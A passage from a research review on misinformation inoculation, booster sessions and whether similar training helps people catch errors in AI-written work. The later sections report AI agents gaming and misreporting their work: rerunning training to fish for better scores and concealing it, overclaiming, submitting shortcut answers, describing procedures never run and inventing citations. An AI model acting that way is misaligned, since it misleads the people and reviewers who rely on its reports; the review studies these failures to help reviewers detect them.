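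The z function from signal detection theory converts the gaps to a scale similar to d. They come to about 0.76, 0.38 and 0.34, close to the 0.74, 0.38 and 0.28 for the climate text. The tests were too different for this to be much more than a coincidence, but in both cases the advantage halved within about two weeks and then changed little.

By the last test, 57% of viewers could not recall the video they had watched, yet they still did better than the control group. PERIL concludes that the skill lasts longer than the memory of the video. That does not contradict Maertens and colleagues, who asked about the content of the lesson, because someone can forget a video and remember its point. These viewers had also taken two earlier tests, which gave them other chances to learn.

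The second PERIL study tested videos on three more techniques with 3,698 adults. Immediate recognition was much better among viewers for all three:

- scapegoating: 73% against 43%
- false causation, which blames broad social trends on one group: 58% against 23%
- collective blame, which holds a whole group responsible for what some members do: 87% against 66%.

The collective blame video made people better at recognising the technique, but it also made the claim it was meant to undermine seem slightly more credible. This increase in credibility appeared again when PERIL retested the video and tried a slightly altered script. A follow-up that measured only recognition would have missed it, however long it ran.

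PERIL evaluated its own videos, and its brief gives no margins of error or dropout figures. PERIL reports that viewers did not simply call everything manipulative, but it doesn't give the numbers behind that check. It also reports that the shortest version, a video of about 20 seconds with an AI-generated presenter, worked well at first but held up less well over time.

### How dropout and repeated tests distort the curve

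People who return for a follow-up are usually not a random sample of those who started. In the second *Bad News* experiment, the share with a strong interest in politics rose from 44% at the start to 51% among those who finished, and the share who followed the news closely rose from 57% to 68%. People with these interests may have learned more from the game initially.

If attentive participants are more likely to return for the follow-up, an effect can seem to last longer than it does, even when the treatment and control groups lose equal numbers. Suppose half the participants are attentive and gain 0.5 from a lesson, while the other half gain 0.1, for an average of 0.30. A month later, everyone has lost half of what they gained, so the true average is 0.15. But if only 40% of people return, and three quarters of those are attentive, the measured average will be 0.20, and the effect will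 seem to have shrunk by a third instead of a half.

The video result in Study 5 may have this problem. The immediate effect of 0.30 comes from 5,703 people, but the later 0.23 comes from the 2,220 who completed all three sessions. They were 53 years old on average, compared with 46 in the two earlier video studies, which recruited through the same company. A fairer comparison would use the same 2,220 people both times.

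Uneven dropout weakened the Peruvian trial of *Bad News*. It was a smaller problem in the 2025 experiments, where dropout rates differed by less than 10 percentage points between groups.

Repeated tests can make an effect look more durable by reminding trained people of the lesson, as may have happened in the first *Bad News* experiment. They can also make it look short-lived if the control group learns from them, as in the PERIL trial. The 2025 game experiment risked this second problem because each group of *Bad News* players took only one test after the game, while the same control group of *Tetris* players took all three. Earlier work had found that repeated testing changed control groups little, but even a small increase in the *Tetris* players' scepticism would have made the later effects of *Bad News* look weaker.

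Researchers can avoid most of the testing problem by recruiting a separate group for each follow-up, so each person takes only one test after the lesson. The climate text experiment did this, which makes its curve the most trustworthy of those described here, but it still lost 48% of the people who were due back after a month.

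## What do booster sessions and immediate tests add?

Researchers give an item rating task straight after a lesson to see whether it worked, but the task also seems to make the lesson's effect last. *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test* (Capewell, Maertens and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 503 people, some of whom watched an inoculation video. Two days later, viewers who had also taken a test immediately after the video were still better than a control group at telling untrustworthy social media posts from neutral ones (d = 0.416, p = .007). Viewers who took their first test after two days did no better than the control group (d = 0.010, p = .854).

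A second experiment, with 673 people and a game instead of a video, had very similar results. Capewell and colleagues also found no sign that unrelated material, such as other videos shown alongside the lesson, interfered with it.

The video experiment was too small to measure these effects precisely. Even if the 503 people were split into only three groups, each d would have a margin of error of about ±0.2, so the video may have left a small effect without the test. Capewell and colleagues conclude that a lesson lasts only if people actively rehearse and apply it. That is too strong as a general rule, because the climate text still had an effect after 29 days (d = 0.28) among people who had taken no test in the meantime. But that text mainly gave people one fact to remember, and learning to use a technique may depend more on practice.

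Hardly anyone who sees a prebunking video as an advertisement then rates ten posts, so trials with an immediate post-test probably overstate how long the effect of such videos lasts among the public. A course for reviewers could include the test, which would take a few minutes.

### Why a test can teach

People usually remember information better if they retrieve it from memory than if they go over it again. Psychologists call this the testing effect, and using it on purpose is called retrieval practice. Leder and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Rowland, which found that the effect is stronger when people also get feedback on their answers. Leder and colleagues had planned to treat the ratings that players gave straight after *Bad News* as an outcome. After collecting the data, they decided that, because of the testing effect, this task was part of the training, and they based their conclusions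 on the ratings a week later.

An item rating task differs from ordinary retrieval practice because participants apply the lesson to new posts instead of repeating what it said. This may strengthen their memory of the lesson, but it may also just make them better at the task. Capewell and colleagues found that the immediate test improved people's memory of what the game had taught, which supports the first possibility. The second is also plausible, because PERIL's control group improved from test to test without having had a lesson. Separating the two requires a control group that takes exactly the same tests as the trained group.

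An immediate test doesn't always help much. All of Leder and colleagues' players took one, but those who got no feedback had gained little a week later. A test also can't preserve something that people never learned. In *Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense*, Hoferer, Jones and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 506 people to five groups. One group read an overview of 14 propaganda techniques. Three groups read a news article with a browser tool that used a language model to highlight propaganda. Depending on the group, the tool also explained the techniques, added factual context or did both. A control group had no help. Everyone also read an article without the tool and answered questions about it, such as whether particular statements were propaganda.

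People scored higher on a critical thinking questionnaire while they had the tool, but the advantage disappeared as soon as they read an article without it. A week later, when 424 of them returned, the groups still had broadly similar scores. Answering questions in the first session produced no lasting benefit, probably because people had relied on the tool and gained little skill that the questions could reinforce.

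### What a second session adds

A booster session refreshes an earlier lesson. Maertens and colleagues tested boosters for all three formats. Participants received the booster eight or nine days after the first session and took the final test about 29 days after the first session.

Boosted participants could do better than a control group purely because of their first lesson. Comparing them with people who had the same first lesson but no booster shows what the booster added. The last two columns of the table show this comparison.

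| Second session | Effect at 29 days, compared with no lesson (d) | Extra memory, compared with one lesson (d) | Extra effect, compared with one lesson (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text: none | 0.281 | | |
| Text: same text again | 0.475 | 0.741 | 0.194 (p = .085) |
| Game: none | Not significant | | |
| Game: shorter second game | Not significant | 0.538 | No figure |
| Video: none | 0.230 | | |
| Video: threat reminder | 0.258 | 0.102 (not significant) | About 0.03 |
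| Video: same video again | 0.250 | 0.331 | About 0.02 |
| Video: memory booster | 0.440 | 0.273 | About 0.21 |

Maertens and colleagues did not report a direct comparison for the videos, so the video figures in the last column are the differences between the effects in the first column.

**Text.** Reading the message a second time clearly helped people remember it. Those who reread it answered about 1.4 more questions correctly on a 12-question memory test than those who read it once. The booster's effect on resistance to the misleading petition is less certain. People who reread the message gave estimates of the scientific consensus that were about 3.7 percentage points higher, but this difference was not significant after a correction for comparing several groups. The comparison was also unplanned, and a Bayesian analysis did not strongly favour either an effect or no effect.

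Timing may also explain some of the benefit. By the final test, boosted participants had last read the message about three weeks earlier, while the others had read it more than four weeks earlier. If the effect of a single reading fades steadily between the measurements at 8 and 29 days, it should be about 0.32 after three weeks. By that estimate, the more recent reading explains about a fifth of the booster's apparent benefit. Adding a group that first reads the message on the day of the booster would be a better check.

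The game booster was a new five-minute version of *Bad News*, in which players chose three techniques to review and used them in a new scenario. Boosted players later remembered more about the original game, answering about one more question correctly than players without the booster. But ratings of misleading posts did not differ reliably between boosted players, other *Bad News* players and the control group (p = .073). The groups were smaller than planned, so this result is inconclusive.

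According to the *Peer Review File*, a reviewer objected that an earlier draft described non-significant results for the game as "mixed evidence". The researchers agreed and changed the wording. The published discussion still lists the second game among the boosters that "were shown to be effective", which is accurate for memory but not for detecting misinformation.

**Video.** Everyone in this experiment took an immediate post-test, and the trained groups then saw one of four second videos:

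- the original inoculation video again
- a threat reminder, which used emotional music and warned about manipulative content without explaining how it works
- a memory booster, which explained again how emotional language misleads people but left out the music and the warning
- an unrelated control video.

Only the memory booster made much difference to how well people told manipulative posts from neutral ones. Its advantage over no booster was 0.21. With about 444 people per group, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.08 to 0.34, so the advantage is probably real. Showing the original video again had almost no effect.

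With the memory booster, the effect at 29 days was about one and a half times the 0.295 measured straight after the first video, although Maertens and colleagues describe the booster as preserving 100% of the original effect. People may have learned something new from the booster. Some participants also dropped out, so the two figures come from different sets of people.

Four of the five boosters improved memory of the lesson, but only the memory video has reasonably clear evidence of improving performance beyond what one lesson achieved. The evidence is weakest for the game. The University of Oxford's press release, *New research reveals psychological booster shots can strengthen resistance* (2025), therefore has a title that fits the memory video well but is too broad for boosters in general.

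### Motivation, memory or both?

Maertens and colleagues set out three models of why inoculation lasts. In the motivation model, the effect lasts as long as people feel motivated to resist misinformation. In the memory model, it lasts as long as they remember the lesson. They favour the third, a combined memory-motivation model, in which motivation helps people remember the lesson and memory then determines how long the effect lasts.

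Their main evidence comes from mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Suppose a lesson raises memory scores by two questions and, among people who had the same lesson, each extra correct answer goes with 0.1 points better discernment. The estimated effect through memory is 2 × 0.1, or 0.2 points. If the lesson improved discernment by 0.25 points in total, memory would seem to account for four fifths of the improvement.

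In the video experiment, memory and motivation together statistically accounted for the whole effect. In the game experiment, people who remembered more gave misleading posts lower ratings, while motivation was related to those ratings only through its link with memory. In the text experiment, memory and motivation were both directly linked to resistance.

These analyses cannot show that remembering the lesson caused people to do better, because the researchers assigned the lesson at random but not how much each person remembered. In the example, the 0.1 points per question could arise entirely because attentive people both remember more and judge posts more carefully.

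Boosters provide a better test of whether better memory leads to better detection, because the researchers assigned them at random. If it does, the boosters that improve memory most should also improve detection most, at least within the same experiment. That did not happen with the videos. Watching the original video again improved memory slightly more than the memory booster did (0.331 against 0.273), but it barely improved detection.

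One possible reason is that the memory test measured the wrong kind of memory. One question asked which example the video had used, such as changing "serious accident" to "horrific accident" in a headline. Seeing the same video twice helps people answer that kind of question, but a fresh explanation may better help them recognise emotional manipulation in a new post. The difference in memory between the two groups was also small enough to be due to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't refute the memory model, but it shows that a higher score on this memory test is not enough to improve detection.

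There is even less evidence about motivation. The threat reminder did not make people more motivated (d = 0.019), so it could not test what more motivation would do, though Maertens and colleagues take its weak result as further support for the importance of memory. None of the other boosters reliably increased motivation either. John Banas, an inoculation researcher who reviewed the paper, doubted that the reminder could ever have worked, because a warning without content gives people nothing to think through. The researchers accepted this point and added it to their discussion.

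### Forgetting the lesson but keeping the skill

The 57% of PERIL's viewers who could no longer recall their video still outperformed the control group. This is compatible with the memory model because people can keep a skill after forgetting the event that taught it to them. Most adults can spell "necessary" without remembering the lesson where they learned it. Maertens and colleagues' tests mixed the two kinds of memory, because some questions were about the event, such as the topic of the messages people had read, and others were about what those messages taught.

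PERIL found that viewers who had forgotten the video still did better than the control group. These viewers were probably less attentive than average to begin with, while the control group included both attentive and inattentive people. That should have put the forgetful viewers at a disadvantage, which strengthens the finding, although the two tests they had taken earlier may have helped them.

A quiz on what a course said is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether people can spot the faults. Some people who fail the quiz will still be able to spot them, and the booster results suggest that people can improve on the quiz without getting better at spotting faults.

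### More than one booster

PERIL suggests that occasional booster videos could make the effect last, but did not test any. Maertens and colleagues found that a 30-second video can work as well as one lasting almost two minutes, and recommend putting effort into boosters instead of longer lessons. They expect several boosters to work much better than one. In their reply to reviewers, they called it "very likely" that the effects would last for many months with more than five boosters.

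Bragg's CNN article about the paper, *This psychological ‘booster’ could help people resist misinformation, a new study finds*, quotes Maertens as expecting some of the effect to last more than a year after three to five boosters, "although it has not been tested". Bragg also writes that, according to the study, a second booster at four weeks could extend the effects to months. This is also a prediction, because no one in the study received two boosters.

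Maertens and colleagues' earlier *Bad News* experiment is still the closest thing to a test of repeated boosters for an inoculation game. In that experiment, repeated tests may have sustained the effect for 13 weeks.

Older inoculation research also offers some support for waiting before a booster. In *The conundrum of the timing of counterarguing effects in resistance* (Pfau, Compton and colleagues, 2006), people received reinforcement messages between 5 and 21 days after inoculation, which kept them producing counterarguments for as long as 44 days. Producing counterarguments is part of how inoculation is supposed to work, but it is not the same as correctly judging new material.

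Pfau and colleagues also compared lessons that refuted the same arguments people would meet later to lessons that refuted different ones. Lessons on the same arguments produced more counterarguing at first, but their effect faded, and lessons on different arguments sustained counterarguing better. This is a reason to vary the examples in a course, but it does not show that varied boosters work better than repeated ones.

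The best evidence that spaced lessons can have lasting effects comes from ordinary media literacy teaching. *Countering Misinformation Early* reports a field experiment with more than 13,500 pupils aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages in Bihar, India. The pupils had four 90-minute classes, about three weeks apart, with homework in between. They became better at telling true information from false and relied less on unreliable news sources. Four months after the course, the effects persisted and extended to political misinformation, although the course had covered health.

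*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) cites an earlier study in India in which a single hour of in-person media literacy training did not measurably improve people's ability to identify misinformation. The contrast with the Bihar course does not show that spacing the lessons made the difference, because the Bihar pupils were a different group of people and received six hours of teaching as well as homework. A fairer test would give two groups the same six hours of material, one in a single day and the other over several months, and test each group the same length of time after its last lesson.

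## Are AI errors enough like manipulation techniques?

AI systems repeat the same kinds of error in many subjects, much as manipulators reuse their techniques. But AI errors are often harder to notice, because a wrong sentence in an AI-written report can look just like a right one.

### Errors that leave no mark in the wording

Some manipulation techniques are visible in the wording, as when a headline changes "serious accident" to "horrific accident." Others are less visible, such as an impersonator's post that may look the same as an official one until the reader checks the account name. Many AI errors are similarly hard to spot from the wording alone.

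*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) traced the numbers in research papers written by AI agents to the files the agents had left behind. One paper gave 0.045 as the error of its new method, but in the files that number was a standard deviation from a different test. Another paper gave 1.57 as the factor by which a method increased the number of computing operations, but the matching number in the files was the time in seconds that one step had taken. Nothing in the wording of either sentence showed that the number was wrong.

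Tone doesn't help much in spotting errors either. Shao (2025) suggests in *New sources of inaccuracy?* that AI errors may persuade people because they sound fluent and authoritative, but adds that researchers still need to test this. AI systems write correct statements fluently too, so a reviewer who learned to distrust confident prose would probably just become more suspicious of everything.

A few AI errors are easy to spot. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 100 invented references from papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One listed its author as "Firstname Lastname". An unfilled placeholder like this was the main fault in only two of the 100.

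### Errors without a motive

Manipulators want something, so readers can usefully ask who gains if people believe a suspicious post. AI errors usually have no such motive behind them. In Shao's example, from February 2025, Google's AI Overview repeated an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as if it were true, though Google had not intended to mislead anyone. Role-play like that in *Bad News* would therefore be an odd way to teach people to spot most AI errors.

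Some AI errors are less innocent. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours each of computing time on specialised chips to invent a better way of training language models. The target was the improvement that human researchers had achieved with a method the models had never seen. Sol achieved 15% of that improvement, and Fable's method brought none.

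Both models nevertheless reported inflated results. When they made little progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, so that chance alone would make some scores look better. The transcripts show that both models recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (checkpoints are saved versions of a model). Fable's write-up mentioned its reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention its own. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how much of this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

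Even without a motive to mislead, AI errors in research often make results look stronger. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, gave 100 research tasks to each of eight AI systems and checked the 800 runs for 45 kinds of failure. In 78.1% of the runs, the system overclaimed and played down negative results. A reviewer can therefore ask, as people who deal with propaganda do, what might be making the result look better than it is.

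### Failure types that change with each model

Propagandists have used scapegoats and fake experts for a long time, so a course on those techniques should stay useful for years. A course on AI errors can go out of date much sooner.

Invented references show how quickly this can happen. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) cites earlier research in which 55% of references from GPT-3.5 and 18% from its successor, GPT-4, did not exist. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) tested three systems from mid-2025 and found few invented references but many with details that didn't match the real paper. The best system, ChatGPT Deep Research, invented none, but only 78% of its references were perfect. These studies covered different subjects and tasks, so they do not give a precise rate of improvement, but they show that the check people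 need to learn can change. Searching for a reference's title would have caught many of GPT-3.5's errors, but it would miss wrong details in a reference to a real paper.

The older error still occurs, since the invented references in the NeurIPS papers date from 2025. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) reports that the AI detection company GPTZero flagged 9,000 of 700,000 citations (1.3%) in submissions to another AI conference, ICLR 2026. The flag meant only that a citation needed a manual check, so some may have been sound.

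Researchers disagree about whether better models will stop describing their own work inaccurately. In Fei and colleagues' study, GPT-5 mini invented sources or similar evidence in 61 of its 100 runs, while GLM-5.2 did so in 13. But claims that the work did not support were about equally common in all eight systems, and Fei and colleagues concluded that stronger models were unlikely to remove them.

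Results from newer models already cast doubt on that prediction. Alfaqeeh and colleagues reanalysed a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote 15 research papers and an AI judge checked whether the papers matched the agents' code and records. GPT-6 Astra's papers failed none of the checks against code. GPT-5.6 Sol's failed 16% and Claude Opus 5.5's failed 28%, while the other six agents' failed between 56% and 84%. The judge was also GPT-6 Astra, which is a reason for caution. However, when Opus 5.5 regraded 30 of the papers, it also found the fewest problems in those by the OpenAI agents, although it passed twice as many papers overall.

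Scores also don't rise steadily with each new model. Claude Opus 5 passed 59.5% of the integrity checks, fewer than the older Opus 4.8 (65.3%), and then Opus 5.5 passed 90.4%. A trainer therefore can't assume that a new model will make the same errors as the last one or make fewer.

### Judging and checking

In an item rating task, people have to decide from the post alone. Reviewers of AI output can often open a cited paper, rerun a calculation or read the log of what an agent did, and may need only a minute to find an error this way, even if it isn't visible in the text.

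Ansari rates a false reference as "very hard" to detect when its link works but leads to a different paper from the one named. Reviewers may take the working link as confirmation. The error is hard to detect because people don't think to compare the two titles, which would reveal the mismatch in seconds.

This difference makes training reviewers more promising. If a course can get them to make the right check at the right moment, it doesn't have to teach them to sense when prose is faulty, which may be impossible. A test in which reviewers only rate short passages would also leave out much of the skill they need.

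### A short list of failure types

Most of the recent evidence comes from AI-written research, because the agents leave code and logs that investigators can compare with the finished paper. The percentages in the table are from Fei and colleagues' 800 runs. An AI judge identified the failures, and in a sample of 50 runs, about 85% of the failures it reported matched human experts' labels. One run could contain several failures.

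| AI failure type | How often | Does it show in the text? | What a reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented or misdescribed source | Citation did not support the sentence: 19.0% | Rarely | Source check |
| Overstated result | Overclaiming with negative results played down: 78.1% | Sometimes, if the summary and the details disagree | Source check, often subject knowledge |
| Unreported shortcut | Circular tests and other shortcuts: 69.0% | Rarely | Check of code or logs, usually subject knowledge |
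| Omission | Critical limitations left out: 62.2% | No, unless another section mentions what is missing | Check of the records, or subject knowledge |
| False claim that work was done | Described a procedure that the code did not implement: 72.1% | Rarely | Check of code or logs |

These rates come from difficult research tasks that the systems attempted without human help, so they are not a good estimate of how often an office report will be wrong.

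Invented and misdescribed sources need different checks. A search will usually show whether a paper exists, but someone has to read the relevant part to learn whether it supports the claim. *FARS* (2026), which describes a system that wrote 166 research papers automatically, lists both faults among the integrity problems its reviewers had to look for. The same distinction applies to numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues, with their annotators, examined 211 claims containing numbers and found that 53 lacked support. In 47 of the 53, the number existed in the agent's files but belonged to something else, such as a different experiment or a single run instead of an average.

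Overstated results can be the hardest errors to judge, even when the report discloses what happened. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models. Astra set the models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reviewer could confirm the 22% from the records and still miss the error if they didn't know that a low limit can cut a model off before it answers.

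Other overstatements are easier to find because the report contradicts itself. The most common failure in Fei and colleagues' study, in 82.5% of runs, was that the system recorded a serious flaw in its own work but kept its conclusion. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes similar behaviour in another experiment, where agents responded to criticism by adding caveats to their existing findings. A reviewer without subject knowledge can look for these contradictions by comparing the headline claim with the caveats or the agent's own review notes.

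Shortcuts can produce a correct answer and still make the work worthless. In one of Fei and colleagues' cases, an agent was supposed to learn from example data how to solve a type of equation. Instead, it found the exact solution in the instructions and submitted it without reading the data. Its answer was almost perfect, so a reviewer who tested only the answer would have passed it. A reader with some knowledge of programming could have noticed that the code was three lines long and contained no learning step.

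Nothing in a finished report points to an omission, so reviewers have to know what should be there. In Epoch AI's training experiment, the problem with the write-ups was largely what they left out. Owen and Bye write that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", but did not make clear that the methods were unhelpful, already known or both. Discovering this required people who knew the earlier research and could read the models' logs.

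Reviewers often don't need to understand the subject to check whether work was done as claimed, although false claims of this kind sound like the most serious type of error. In the benchmark that Alfaqeeh and colleagues reanalysed, one paper claimed 400 rounds of training where the log showed 320, and another claimed ten repetitions where the agent had run nine. Anyone who can find the log can compare the numbers, but many reviewers receive only the finished document.

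The list does not cover everything that can be wrong with AI work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and found that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. In the research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings. A report can miss the key findings even if every source is real and every number is right.

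### Would general training help?

The argument for general training is that these failure types recur. Fei and colleagues' tasks came from seven scientific fields, and overclaiming and circular testing were among the ten most common failures in all eight systems. Invented references also appear well outside science. Ansari mentions a US government report that needed corrections and a consulting report that led to a refund of 98,000 Australian dollars, and Shao mentions legal filings. There is much less evidence of the other failure types outside research, perhaps because they are harder for outsiders to prove.

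The main objection is that being able to name a type of error does not mean being able to find it. Three to five AI experts, who probably knew that language models invent references, reviewed each of the NeurIPS papers with invented references. Ansari's data do not show whether any reviewer looked up the references and was fooled, and it seems more likely that most did not look. Either way, knowing about this type of error was not enough. The feedback experiment with *Bad News* players is another reason for doubt, because naming the manipulation technique added no benefit beyond telling players whether they were right.

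A reviewer can also know what to look for and choose the wrong check. Suppose a course warns that AI agents make up numbers, and a reviewer responds by searching the agent's files for every number in a report. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this approach, it accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, because most of them appeared somewhere in the files. The reviewer needs to check whether each number belongs to the result described in the sentence.

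Giving the job to another AI system would not fully solve the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, even when given the written instructions the human annotators used and the three closest matches from the files.

General training therefore looks most promising for errors that a reviewer can find by comparing two things, such as a citation with its source or a claim with a log. It looks least promising for errors like the 22% of runs without an answer, where a reviewer who makes every comparison correctly still needs to understand the subject.

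### What extra suspicion costs

The reviewer in the earlier example became more suspicious without judging any better. Their hit rate rose from 60% to 75%, and their false alarm rate rose from 10% to 19.5%.

Suppose this reviewer checks 100 outputs, of which 10 are faulty:

| | Before the course | After the course | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs caught (of 10) | 6 | 7.5 | +1.5 |
| Sound outputs wrongly flagged (of 90) | 9 | 17.55 | +8.55 |
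| Total flagged | 15 | 25.05 | +10.05 |
| Share of flags that are right | 40% | 30% | −10 points |

The reviewer wrongly flags almost six more sound outputs for each extra error caught. If each flag takes half an hour to follow up, the extra flags take about five hours per 100 outputs, or about three hours and 20 minutes for each extra error caught. That may be worthwhile if the error is an invented case in a court filing, but it is a lot of time for a minor mistake in an internal summary. Colleagues may also start to ignore the reviewer if 70% of the flags are wrong.

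The downside depends heavily on how common errors are. The next table applies the same change in hits and false alarms to outputs with different numbers of errors.

| Faulty outputs per 100 | Extra errors caught | Extra sound outputs flagged | Extra false alarms per extra error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.5 | 4.75 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 8.55 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 9.31 | 31 |

The same level of suspicion wastes more effort as AI systems improve. A reviewer who learned to be wary of an AI system when half its reports were faulty would need to be less wary of one that got 98 out of 100 right, unless the remaining errors were much more serious.

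Better discernment avoids this trade-off. If a course taught the reviewer a check that raised the hit rate to 75% and left the false-alarm rate at 10%, the reviewer would catch the same 1.5 extra errors without flagging additional sound outputs. The check would still take time, but it would often show whether an output was wrong instead of leaving the reviewer with a vague doubt.

A failed check does not always mean the work is wrong, though. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built an automatic checker that approved a number only when the surrounding words matched its source in the files. It was right about 78 of the 85 numbers it approved. Human annotators judged that 80 of the 126 numbers it did not approve were properly supported, so a reviewer who flagged all 126 would have been wrong about most of them.

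## What happened when people were taught about AI errors?

Researchers have tried to prepare people for AI errors with anything from one sentence on a screen to hours of practice with a machine that sometimes fails. Practice produced the largest improvements, but in engineering students supervising a simulated spacecraft with a machine that looked for broken valves. Experiments with AI-written text have mostly used warnings and short explanations, which produced smaller and less consistent improvements.

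### Warnings

The simplest preparation is a warning label. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested one on answers from GPT-3.5, a model that is now long out of date. They had the model write three answers to each of 54 general-knowledge questions: a correct one, one with a subtle falsehood (a "minor hallucination") and one with a glaring falsehood (a "major hallucination"). For the question of what colour the sun is when viewed from space, the correct answer was white, the subtly false one was pale violet, and the glaringly false one was neon green, which space agencies were supposedly keeping secret.

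Each of the 419 participants rated 18 answers, six of each kind, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). For about half of them, every answer came with a line saying that responses "may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

| Answer | Average rating, no warning | Average rating, warning | Recognised as false, no warning | Recognised as false, warning |
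|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 4.00 | | |
| Minor hallucination | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25% | 32% |
| Major hallucination | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48% | 57% |

The warning lowered ratings of the false answers (d of about 0.22 for minor hallucinations and 0.30 for major ones). It did not lower ratings of the correct answers, although those were high enough to fall substantially, so discernment seems to have improved a little. Even with the warning in view, people still missed about two thirds of the subtle falsehoods.

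The label included no advice on what to look for, so it probably worked by getting people to use knowledge they already had, much as payment for correct answers did in the misinformation studies. Nahar and colleagues suggest that their participants may have been better than the general public at telling true from false, and that extra motivation cannot help people who lack the ability or knowledge to find the error.

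The experiment's conditions also favoured the warning, because two thirds of the answers were false and the researchers had told the model to make things up. If a system were right 98 times out of 100, a warning would usually be irrelevant, and people might stop reading it. Even in this experiment, the warning made people dislike false answers more often but did not stop them from liking or sharing those answers.

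A warning can also make people more suspicious without helping them tell real news from fake. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 897 Canadian adults to three groups. One group watched a two-minute video showing how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney could produce a fake news story about Vladimir Putin being convicted of war crimes. Another watched a similar video about using the same tools for art, and the third saw no video. Everyone then looked at four genuine news items and four AI-generated fakes and said whether each event had really happened.

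The disinformation video didn't help people tell genuine items from fake ones. Discernment (*d′*) was 0.14 after the video and 0.12 without one, so both groups did little better than guessing. Viewers of the video called more items fake, including genuine ones. Their odds of answering "fake" were 16% higher, which is an increase of about four percentage points if people would otherwise call half the items fake. When asked what they thought of the video, many said they no longer knew what to believe.

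The evidence for this extra suspicion is weaker than it looks. The analysis behind it counted more than 7,000 answers as separate observations, although each person gave eight, and this tends to make a difference look more certain than it is. When Tulin and colleagues calculated a response bias for each person, the groups did not differ significantly (p = .117). The study was also about fakes that people make with AI, not mistakes that AI systems make.

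The two experiments may disagree because their participants differed in how well they could act on the warning. Someone who doubts that the sun is neon green can draw on general knowledge. The Canadian participants had only a headline and a picture to go on, and the video had given them no tips on recognising fakes.

### Inoculation against AI as a source

An inoculation can go further than a warning by explaining why a source is unreliable. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on this approach, with 1,223 American adults in total. Most read a one-sided article written with ChatGPT that argued for trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. A control group read a neutral text. After a one-minute word puzzle, participants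 rated how far they agreed with seven statements about the theory and how much they trusted AI-generated information.

In the first experiment, the inoculation was a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems pick up biases from their training text and sometimes produce false claims. The second experiment used a longer version, which added that AI systems can invent statistics, quotes and studies and attribute them to real or fake experts. It also tested debunking, a short note after the article saying that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading and its evidence largely incorrect.

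The table compares each group with people who read the same article, attributed to ChatGPT, without any help. Spearing and colleagues reported the effects of 0.25 and 0.36, and the other figures are estimates from their test statistics and group sizes.

| What participants read besides the article | Drop in trust in AI-generated information (d) | Drop in the article's influence (d) |
|---|---|---|
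| Experiment 1: inoculation | 0.43 | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Experiment 2: longer inoculation | 0.38 | 0.25 (not significant) |
| Experiment 2: debunking | Not significant | 0.36 |
| Experiment 2: longer inoculation and debunking | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Both inoculations made people trust AI less in general, but neither significantly reduced the article's influence on them. Debunking did reduce it, and combining inoculation with debunking worked best. Readers who received both no longer differed reliably from people who had never seen the article.

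Debunking and inoculation did not differ significantly in the second experiment (p = .41), and the longer inoculation came fairly close to significance on its own (p = .071), so the results don't show that debunking works and inoculation doesn't. A simple average of the two inoculation effects is 0.16, give or take about 0.2, which is consistent with a small benefit or none.

The difference between general trust and the article's influence matters more for reviewers. The longer inoculation described fake experts, and the article that followed cited one, a Professor Michael Roberts, who had supposedly shown that tax incentives raised innovation and patent filings by 30%. ChatGPT had invented the professor, the finding and a conference. Participants who had just read the longer inoculation were still swayed by the article. Spearing and colleagues suspect that they became more sceptical but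 knew too little economics to see what was wrong with the arguments.

Alternatively, participants may have doubted the professor but agreed with the theory anyway. The questionnaire covered tax cuts and their benefits but not the evidence in the article, so it could not detect this. A test for reviewers would need a question about whether the source is real.

Debunking gave people some of the knowledge they lacked, but reviewers would usually have to find the correction themselves, for instance by searching for Professor Roberts and finding nothing. An inoculation that only warns that AI systems invent experts doesn't teach them to do that search.

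The first experiment also tested the line that ChatGPT displayed at the time, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Participants saw it once, after the article, and it had no measurable effect on their trust or their reasoning. A passage praising the accuracy of AI systems had no effect either. In both experiments, the article was about as persuasive with ChatGPT's name on it as with a human author's.

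*Active Inoculation Against AI-Generated Misinformation*, a preprint, reports a better result from an experiment with 400 people. Participants read a misleading AI-generated article about the dangers of nanoparticles in sunscreen. Explaining how AI-generated information can mislead people reduced both their general trust in AI and the article's effect on their beliefs. Adding an educational activity reduced both further, though the article still had some influence in every group. Because participants who did the activity also received the explanation, the further reduction may have come from the extra teaching rather than from active participation.

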